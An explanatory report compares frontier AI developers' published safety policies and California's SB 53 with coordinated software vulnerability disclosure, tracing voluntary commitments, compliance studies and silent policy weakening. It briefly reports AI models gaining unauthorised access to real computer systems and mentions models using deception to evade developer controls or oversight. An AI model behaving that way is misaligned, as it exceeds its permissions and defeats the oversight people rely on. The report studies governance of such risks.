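# Transparency requirements for frontier AI developers' safety policies, and what vulnerability disclosure adds to coordination among developers

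## Safety policies and vulnerability disclosure: the two practices and why they are compared

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2023 such companies have published documents describing how they look for severe risks in their models, such as help with building biological weapons, and what they do about the risks they find. Publication was voluntary at first, but in September 2025 California made parts of it compulsory. Disclosure is an older practice in the software industry. Someone who finds a security weakness in a program customarily tells its maker first, allows time for a repair, and then tells the public.

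Both practices move safety information out of the company that holds it, and this information may protect people who have no dealings with that company. But the two practices share very different kinds of information, and the difference matters if disclosure is meant to help rival AI developers act together.

### What frontier developers publish

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. That definition changes as models improve, which suits a discussion paper better than a statute. California's law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead sets a threshold of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, including any later fine-tuning.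 A developer counts as "large", and takes on heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. Other laws and proposals set their own thresholds.

The central document is the safety policy, which goes by several names, including safety framework, frontier AI framework and, in Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), "Secure Development Framework". At its core, such a policy usually commits the developer to put certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models past that threshold, Anthropic promises automated filters, exemptions from those filters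 only for trusted users, continual searches for jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards), and security controls intended partly to prevent theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

A system card summarises how a developer tested a particular model, what the tests showed and which safeguards apply. California accepts a system card in place of a separate "transparency report", which must include basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, Anthropic noted that it had concluded the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective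 judgement than the company would like.

A risk report covers all of a developer's models. Anthropic added the requirement to its policy in February 2026, and according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, a report is due every three to six months. Each report is supposed to explain what the models can do, how they might cause harm and how the safeguards affect that risk, and then to judge the overall level of risk and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic published a narrower forerunner, the Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, on February 10, 2026. It covered one model and only the dangers from a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

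An incident report covers something that has already gone wrong. California's list of "critical safety incidents" is short and strict:

- access to, changes to or theft of model weights, without authorisation, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
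- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

An incident report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Developers have 15 days to file, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights if the thief used them in an attack that injured someone, but not if nobody was harmed. Developers can also report more than the law requires. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and nothing in that description would meet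 California's definition of a reportable incident.

### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

Vulnerability disclosure starts from the assumption that flaws are normal. The international standard is ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), usually cited as ISO/IEC 29147. ISO confirmed it in 2024 and has since marked it for revision. BSI's *Information technology* (2020) reproduces the text as a British standard. The standard defines a vulnerability as a behaviour or set of conditions in a system, product, component or service that violates a security policy, written or unwritten. A login page that admits anyone who types an extremely long password would qualify. According to the standard, modern software is so complex that producing it without vulnerabilities is impractical.

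Publishing a flaw before a repair exists shows attackers how to exploit it, but keeping it secret leaves users exposed to anyone who finds it independently. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a process for reducing attackers' advantage while the flaw is being repaired. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between the people who find flaws and the companies that must repair them. Participants repeatedly ask, "Who else needs to know what, and when?", and the process ends when nobody else needs to know anything.

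A typical case that passes through CERT/CC runs as follows:

1. A finder discovers the flaw and reports it. The report can go straight to the maker of the software, known as the vendor. If the vendor does not answer, or if many vendors are involved, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to help. It declines some valid reports because they are minor or because it lacks the time.
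3. CERT/CC contacts the vendor and sets an embargo, the agreed period in which those who know of the flaw keep it from the public.
4. The vendor develops a patch, with help from CERT/CC if necessary. Where possible, other companies that build on the vendor's product get the patch privately, so that they can prepare their own updates.
5. The vendor or CERT/CC assigns a CVE identifier (the letters stand for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). This is a public reference number, so that everyone who discusses the flaw can be sure they mean the same one.
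6. The vendor and the finder comment on a draft of the public notice, typically one to two weeks before it appears.
7. On the agreed date the parties publish. The notice describes the flaw and how to get the patch, and the CVE record goes into a public list.

Users still have to install the patch, so the quality of the notice matters. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the US National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The guide recommends that the notice state the affected products and versions, the root cause, the severity and whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw. It tells vendors to avoid "silent fixes", repairs shipped without mentioning the flaw, because users are much less likely to install them. It also recommends a safe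 harbor, a promise that the vendor will treat good-faith research within its rules as authorised and will not sue over it. Researchers have faced legal threats for this work.

The length of the embargo is set by custom and varies between organizations. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default of 45 days, whether or not a patch exists by then. The better-known figure is 90 days, which Google's team of vulnerability researchers, Project Zero, has used since 2014. Under its current *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch, and Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes the details that day, although a vendor that needs only a little longer can ask for 14 days' grace. When attackers are already using the flaw against real users, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

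The deadline works because the vendor knows that publication will follow. According to Dark Reading's *Google's Project Zero Policy Change Mandates 90-Day Disclosure*, vendors took more than six months to resolve some of Project Zero's reports in 2014, but by 2019 they resolved 97.7% of them within 90 days. That figure covers only one team, which has Google's name behind it, and a lone researcher may well wait longer. The improvement is still consistent with CERT/CC's argument for publishing unpatched flaws, which is that without an orderly route to publication, people who find flaws often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act.

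A longer embargo is not always safer. CISA and its partners point out that an attacker may find the same flaw during the embargo, and that each additional person who knows about it makes a leak more likely. The volume of reports also matters. By July 2026, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, had reported that disclosure at AI scale had overwhelmed software maintainers.

### When one flaw affects many makers

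The steps above mostly assume a single vendor. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* covers flaws in many products at once, usually because the products share a component. Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that a large part of the web used for encryption. According to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*, around 500,000 servers were vulnerable, about 17% of certified secure web servers.

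One party can fix a shared component, but every company that uses it in a product must then adopt the fix and pass it on. On Android, a fix might have had to go from a library's author to Google, then to the phone's manufacturer, and then to the network carrier before reaching the phone. CERT/CC found that each extra step made the fix less likely to arrive promptly, or at all.

Coordination gets harder when separate developers have each built the same flaw into their own code, because there is no single fix to share. CERT/CC once identified more than 23,000 Android apps that failed to protect encrypted connections properly, in part because their developers had made the same errors, and it had to deal with thousands of vendors. Flaws in a shared technical specification are even harder to coordinate, because products that follow the specification tend to inherit them. The 2002 flaws in SNMP,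 a protocol for managing network equipment, were of this kind, and CERT/CC still counts them among the most complex cases it has coordinated.

These cases require competitors to cooperate in an unusual way. Each has to write its own fix, keep the same secret as its rivals, and perhaps delay releasing a finished patch until slower vendors are ready. CERT/CC acknowledges that fairness is difficult here, since a coordinator is almost certain either to miss someone or to keep someone waiting. It often shares the details even with vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable, if it trusts them and they can contribute to a solution.

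ISO/IEC 29147 describes coordination as especially important when a flaw affects several vendors. But PortSwigger notes that ISO standards usually address vendors and focus on dealings between two parties. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, wrote separate guidelines for everyone in the supply chain. This cooperation is limited to one flaw, usually lasts weeks or months, and does not require any company to hold back its products in general.

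### Ecosystem security

A company with no flaws in its own code could still be attacked through Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, if it ran that software. Ecosystem security therefore concerns the safety of all the developers, software makers, operators and users who depend on one another. One party's weakness exposes others, so what one party knows is useful to all of them, including its competitors.

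People use "ecosystem" for quite different groups. CERT/CC writes of the Android ecosystem, meaning the chain of firms between a programmer and a phone, and elsewhere of a "security ecosystem" in which searching for flaws plays a critical part. In 2023, the UK government wanted safety practices to spread within the "AI ecosystem", which included smaller businesses far from the frontier. In Anthropic's 2026 policy, "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole" refers to the danger to society from the combined actions of all AI developers.

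Software makers and AI developers are exposed to one another's weaknesses in different ways. Software makers expose one another through shared code. AI developers also face this problem as users of ordinary software, and Anthropic's published security plans include continual scanning of the outside components its systems rely on. But a frontier developer's models are largely its own, so weak safeguards in a rival's model do not make Anthropic's model vulnerable. They can still lead to harm for everyone, because a person whom one company's model refuses to help with a weapon can try another company's model. A developer can therefore benefit from a rival's knowledge of what goes wrong and which safeguards hold, but it has no line of faulty code to replace, and it cannot repair a weakness it learns of in a rival's model.

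The UK government directly linked the two practices in the same 2023 document. It suggested that AI developers set up a process for receiving reports of jailbreaks and similar weaknesses, and compared this to the "bug bounty" programs in which software companies pay outsiders for reports of vulnerabilities. Such weaknesses in a model or its safeguards are called model flaws, and reports of them have much more in common with vulnerability reports than safety policies do.

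### Five points of comparison

| | Vulnerability disclosure | Safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| What it discloses | A specific defect in named products and versions | Intentions, risk thresholds and procedures for present and future models |
| To whom | The vendor first, then others who can help with the fix, then the public | The public, with sensitive details removed |
| When | After an embargo, often 45 or 90 days, and sooner if attacks have begun | Ideally before the danger arises, with updates afterwards; California requires a review at least once a year |
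| Whether a fix exists | Usually, by the day of publication | Not necessarily; the policy may promise safeguards that nobody has yet built |
| Who can check it | The vendor, the coordinator and, after publication, other researchers with access to the product | Mainly the developer, and any outsiders to whom it gives access |

Most of these differences come from the difference in subject matter. A vulnerability report describes a defect that other people can test. The finder can supply a demonstration, the vendor can repeat it, and the finder can try the attack again once the patch is ready. Disputes do occur, and CERT/CC publishes vendors' objections in its notices, but both sides can test the disputed defect on a computer.

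A safety policy describes what a company intends to do and how it will decide. In 2023 the UK government hoped for thresholds so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one, but it conceded in the same passage that the science of testing AI was too young to provide tests that would reliably detect every risk. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 is not that specific either. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers for "a strong argument" that a given catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, and it acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. A competitor can read such a policy, learn from it and copy it, but cannot run it to see whether it works.

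Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a company has followed its own procedures. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. They were probably minor, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but the public learned of them because the company chose to investigate and report them. A software vendor has less control over disclosure, because the person who finds a vulnerability is often an outsider who can publish at any time, even after bringing in CERT/CC.

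Shared vocabulary can obscure these differences. "Secure development" is an established phrase in software security, and ISO/IEC 29147 lists "improving secure development" among the tasks that surround the handling of a vulnerability. Anthropic's 2025 term "Secure Development Framework" may come from that field, but Anthropic did not explain the name's origin. It compared the framework to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to similar documents from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The closest software counterpart is probably the vulnerability disclosure policy, in which a vendor explains how it will receive and handle reports. Such a policy is useful, but it is separate from the reports themselves.

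Of the four kinds of document that frontier developers produce, the incident report is the most similar to a vulnerability report because it concerns a particular event, but it is shared differently. In California, developers send it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it is exempt from public-records requests. The state may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not list rival developers as recipients. The law also provides for an annual summary from January 2027, but the incidents in it will be anonymised and aggregated, so other developers are unlikely to learn from it what to fix.

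## 2023 to 2024: developers promise to publish their safety policies

Two years before California's law, the leading developers had promised to publish safety information, encourage outsiders to report flaws, and work towards sharing information with one another. Seven companies made the first voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, recorded in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In October 2023 the UK government asked developers to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. Sixteen companies signed further voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

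| | Publication | Vulnerability reporting | Information sharing between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | A report on each significant new model | Bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses, or AI systems added to existing bug bounty programs | Membership of a forum that can circulate information on risks |
| UK request, October 2023 | The company's safety policies, before the November summit | A process for receiving and handling reports, including reports of jailbreaks | Risk assessments, safeguards and incidents, as appropriate |
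| Seoul, May 2024 | A safety framework with risk thresholds, before the next summit in February 2025 | Incentives for outsiders to find and report problems | A promise "to work toward information sharing" |

Of the three, only publication had a deadline, so it was the only one on which outsiders could say a company was late.

### What the companies agreed to

The seven companies at the White House were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to report on each major model when they released it, but not to publish a safety policy. The reports would include the model's limitations, the safety tests the company had run and the results of adversarial testing, much as system cards do now.

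On information sharing, companies promised to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards, and the forum "can" also pass on news of emerging risks and of attempts to get around safeguards. A company could therefore keep this promise by joining a forum and telling the other members nothing. The promise on model weights was more concrete. Companies would restrict access to staff whose jobs required it and run a program to detect insider threats.

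The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the administration changed the test at that point to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. Under the July wording, a company behind the frontier could have released one model after another without these promises applying to any of them. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

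The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that they gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The UK government published its guidance on October 27, 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit. It described nine processes that a safety policy might cover and stressed that it was not mandating any combination of them. It was more specific than the White House about sharing between rivals, suggesting that developers give details of their risk assessments and safeguards to other AI companies as well as to governments. It also suggested that they tell the government when a model reached a risk threshold, and again before releasing that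 model.

Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to allow testing of their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised.

The Seoul signatories included most of the American developers, along with companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Each promised to publish a framework that would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. They also promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. This commitment went much further than anything in the White House text because it could require a company to abandon a product.

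Signatories could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would still give more detail to "trusted actors", but the only examples in the text are home governments and bodies those governments appoint, so a rival developer had no clear claim to the information.

Four more companies had signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025: Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed domestic commitments that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strikingly similar to the Seoul text. Among other things, they promised to test for severe threats and to be open about what their models could and could not do.

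### The first policies

Anthropic published the first safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before either summit. METR, a nonprofit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea earlier that year. OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit.

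All three policies tie particular safeguards to particular dangerous abilities. Under the second version of OpenAI's policy, for example, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked them for nine elements. All twelve developers described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine said when they would hold back a release, and eight said when they would halt development. Only seven said they would test models in a way that draws out their full ability, which matters because a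 weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

This count measures what the policies include, not how strong they are. Even by this measure, some companies' policies lacked contents they had promised at Seoul. METR found no capability thresholds in the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, and no conditions for halting development or deployment in Cohere's.

The thresholds also differ. Most of the policies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and half cover the automation of AI research, but the companies measure danger against different baselines. OpenAI considers how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta's threshold might not apply, while OpenAI's still would. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models,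 follow their own policies and reach opposite decisions.

None of METR's nine common elements covers reports of flaws from outsiders or exchanges between developers, though some individual policies mention these subjects.

### How well companies kept their promises

Around the Seoul deadline in February 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies with a published policy, although xAI's was only a draft. Seven signatories had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nvidia later published a policy, bringing the total to twelve of the twenty signatories by the end of 2025.

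The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, concluded that most of the original sixteen had not met every part of the promise. Its examples included Meta and xAI, which had both published something.

Nobody had set up a way to monitor the White House commitments, so Wang and colleagues tried to do it using what the companies had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied each one to all sixteen signatories. Two researchers scored every case separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the top score of 83%, and Apple came last with 13%.

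Companies averaged 34.4% on vulnerability reporting, and eight scored zero. Salesforce, for instance, pointed to its bug bounty program but did not say that the program covered its AI systems, so it received no credit.

Of the eight commitments, weight security had the lowest score, 16.7%, and eleven companies scored zero. Only Anthropic disclosed that it had a program for detecting insider threats. The low score is hard to interpret because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences, and some of the signatories largely do not develop models. Still, at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

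For information sharing, the results varied widely between the four indicators:

- belonging to a forum or other mechanism for sharing: 100%
- sharing information with other companies: 43.75%
- belonging to a forum that shares information on risks: 37.5%
- sharing non-public information with government: 12.5%

Every company earned the first of these points by joining the US AI Safety Consortium, which a government agency set up. Without that point, the average for information sharing falls from 48% to 31%. Companies earned most of the credit for sharing information on risks by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members later made a more detailed agreement about sharing flaws. Meta said it had kept the commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only sharing that went beyond publication. That reading seems right, since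 public reporting was a separate commitment.

These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and some may have shared information with rivals in confidence. The overall average may also be too high, because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images.

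In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores probably reflect, at least in part, companies' choices about what to promise.

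Anthropic and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90% on sharing information with peers and government because they specified what they would share and with whom. Seven of the twelve scored 25% or less. OpenAI scored only 10%, although Wang and colleagues had awarded it all four points for information sharing. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had shown evidence of sharing information, but its safety policy did not specify what it would share in future. A rival deciding how far to rely on OpenAI would want to know about both its past sharing and its commitments.

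### Changing a policy without saying so

At Seoul, the companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, if they explained the changes publicly. In its February 2025 policy, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that this commitment had disappeared by August, leaving a statement that xAI "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. xAI had also promised in February to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it said only that it might do so.

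*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how common such changes were. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve pairs of successive policy versions from seven developers and looked for material changes, such as a higher threshold or a "must" that had become a "may". For eight of the pairs, the company published some account of the revision. Those accounts omitted 30% of the material changes and indicated only the general area of another 34%, so a reader could not have learned from them how 64% of the changes altered the policy. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed at Seoul.

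Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed them, or moved them out of the policy's binding text. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and when these are included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all changes. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Readers could not identify 70% of the weakenings from the company's account, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

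The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Zhu used Claude models to help with the coding, no second person coded the changes independently, and the models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had described a change adequately. The individual examples are easier to verify. Google DeepMind had partly defined a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research with an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It replaced this with "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. In its beta policy, OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The second version kept only a discretionary clause about outside testing, and OpenAI did not mention the change in its twelve-item list of revisions.

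Anthropic is the only developer that publishes marked-up comparisons showing every edit to its safety policy. It published them for five revisions but not for the largest one, in February 2026, which made some of its commitments depend on what rivals do.

Even a policy that never changed would have been difficult to enforce. Anthropic promised an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. G42 promised annual external audits, and most of the others promised nothing comparable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several systems of AI governance and rates voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six dimensions, while the EU's AI Act fails on none. It fails them on legitimacy, for example, because companies write the commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria for judging them. These ratings are qualitative,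 but there is little doubt about the underlying facts. A company that withdrew its policy altogether would have broken a promise to two governments, but the Seoul commitments set no penalty for doing so.

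## 2025: the first proposals to make publication compulsory, and California's law

A law can penalize developers for breaking their safety policies, which the Seoul commitments did not do. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take a comprehensive set of precautions before training a frontier model and to hire outside auditors to check their compliance. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

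The proposals that made progress in 2025 required much less. Anthropic published one in July, and Newsom signed a new California bill, SB 53, in September. Both leave the choice of safeguards to the developer, which must publish its choices, follow them and tell the truth about whether it has done so.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic intended its two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* for use at the federal, state or international level.

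Anthropic's proposal would cover companies that develop frontier models, which a law would define by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. Anthropic left the figures open and invited start-ups to comment. Its examples were annual revenue of around $100 million, or around $1 billion a year in research and development or capital expenditure. A test based on revenue alone would miss a young company that spent $1 billion on training before it had any customers.

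The proposal names two kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and significant harm from a model that acts autonomously against the intentions of its developers and users. Neither description covers a criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid if the model is following instructions.

Each company would have to write a safety policy, follow it, and post it on a public website. The policy would have to:

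- identify the models it applies to
- describe how the company plans to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks
- explain how the company can change the policy
- name a corporate officer responsible for carrying it out
- describe how employees can raise concerns, and what protects them from retaliation

Before releasing a model, the company would separately confirm that it had implemented the policy. It would then publicly certify its own compliance, with no outside verification required. It would publish a system card with each new model and whenever it gave an existing model a substantial new capability. It could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security, provided that it briefly identified and justified each omission.

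The enforcement clauses ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. The ban is also meant to protect whistleblowers. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report a breach of the law, and a company that ignores its own voluntary policy may not have broken any law. If lying about compliance were illegal, an employee who exposed the lie could rely on existing protections. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but a company would have 30 days to fix a violation. The proposal does not suggest an amount for the penalties, require incident reporting, or give independent evaluators a role.

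Anthropic gave two reasons for leaving the safeguards to developers. Methods for evaluating models go out of date within months, so standards fixed in law could soon require the wrong tests. Agreed standards were also still months or years away, and Anthropic wanted an interim measure that would show policymakers whether they needed to go further. Political conditions also favoured a modest proposal. Axios noted at the time that the Trump administration was not interested in strict rules.

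Such a law rewards vague promises, because it is harder to show that a developer broke a promise to act "as appropriate" than that it skipped a specific test it had committed to run. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve policies they scored used phrases of this kind for significant decisions, such as whether to pause development. They concluded that the policies were more useful to the companies than to anyone trying to hold the companies to account.

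They also argued for publishing anyway, because once one company makes a specific commitment, its competitors find it harder to call it impractical. Poor results in a public comparison may also hurt a company with recruits and regulators. These arguments are plausible, but companies had been publishing policies for two years by then, and their scores were still low. Penalties could make the problem worse by giving a company's lawyers a reason to remove anything precise.

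### What other companies asked for

OpenAI wanted California to accept other governments' rules in place of its own. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He noted that OpenAI had announced its intention to sign the Code and had committed to testing with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI would therefore have met the state's requirements almost immediately.

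Lehane argued that federal testers have access to sensitive information and national security expertise that a state lacks. That is a good argument for federal testing, but the proposal would have counted signing an agreement as compliance, regardless of what the tests later found. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called the proposal regulatory arbitrage, meaning that it tried to choose the most convenient regulator. Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies could bear more easily.

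In its public case, OpenAI (2025) warned that the roughly 1,000 bills then before state legislatures could produce a patchwork of laws that slowed innovation without improving safety. Anthropic also preferred a federal law. The two companies disagreed mainly about what states should do in the absence of one, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

*Landmark laws for AI transparency*, by Shen and Lim, describes OpenAI and Meta as giving California's law soft support while warning about a patchwork of state laws. The news article *California's newly signed AI law*, citing the New York Times, reports that Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz pledged up to $200 million to two political committees that support politicians friendly to the AI industry. It also reports that companies pushed for federal legislation to override state AI rules.

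Andreessen Horowitz opposed the approach itself. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, argued that states should act against harmful uses of AI, not dictate how people build it. Google's stance later drew criticism. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that Google DeepMind bring its public policy positions into line with its leaders' stated safety commitments, and makes much the same recommendation to OpenAI.

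Much of the formal opposition in California came from trade associations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. A legislative summary in September named only one frontier developer, Anthropic, as a supporter, although some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

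### How SB 53 became narrower

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study the subject. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which had known that smoking causes cancer and concealed it. Developers know the most about their models' risks, so the report recommended giving policymakers and outside experts access to that knowledge.

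SB 53 put some of the group's recommendations into law, but legislators cut the bill back to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes, which include these:

- Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
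- They limited some categories of reportable incident to cases in which somebody is actually harmed.
- They made assessments of risk from internal use confidential.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

Without the audits, the bill was much closer to what Anthropic had proposed. Its revenue threshold became weaker than the one Anthropic had given as an example, which was also $100 million. The outcome fits a wider pattern among state bills up to June 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest bills failed to gain enough support, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

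### What the law requires

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. A developer that counts as large under the law must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety policy. According to the text in AGORA, the policy must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and judging whether a model has reached them
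3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the policy, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that these processes happen
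10. managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The important phrase in California's law is "describes how". According to the committee's analysis, the law prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A company that never uses outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so.

The law covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as Anthropic's proposal does, and models that evade control. It adds cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision. It still does not cover a cyberattack in which a person directs the model throughout. The definition also excludes information publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model.

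Transparency reports cover only models that a developer releases, but a company may use a powerful model internally for months beforehand. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must limit access to staff who need to know. Neither the public nor other developers can obtain the summaries, although a rival's unreleased models may be what developers most want to know about.

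| | Anthropic's proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety policy | The largest developers; example thresholds of $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in R&D or capital spending | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million |
| Statement of compliance | The company certifies its own compliance | No certificate, but a summary of the steps taken for each new model |
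| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Internal use | No separate report | Confidential summaries, normally every three months |
| False statements | Banned if intentionally false or materially misleading | Banned if materially false or misleading, unless made reasonably and in good faith |
| Penalties | No amount given; 30 days to put a violation right | Up to $1 million per violation; no period for putting it right |

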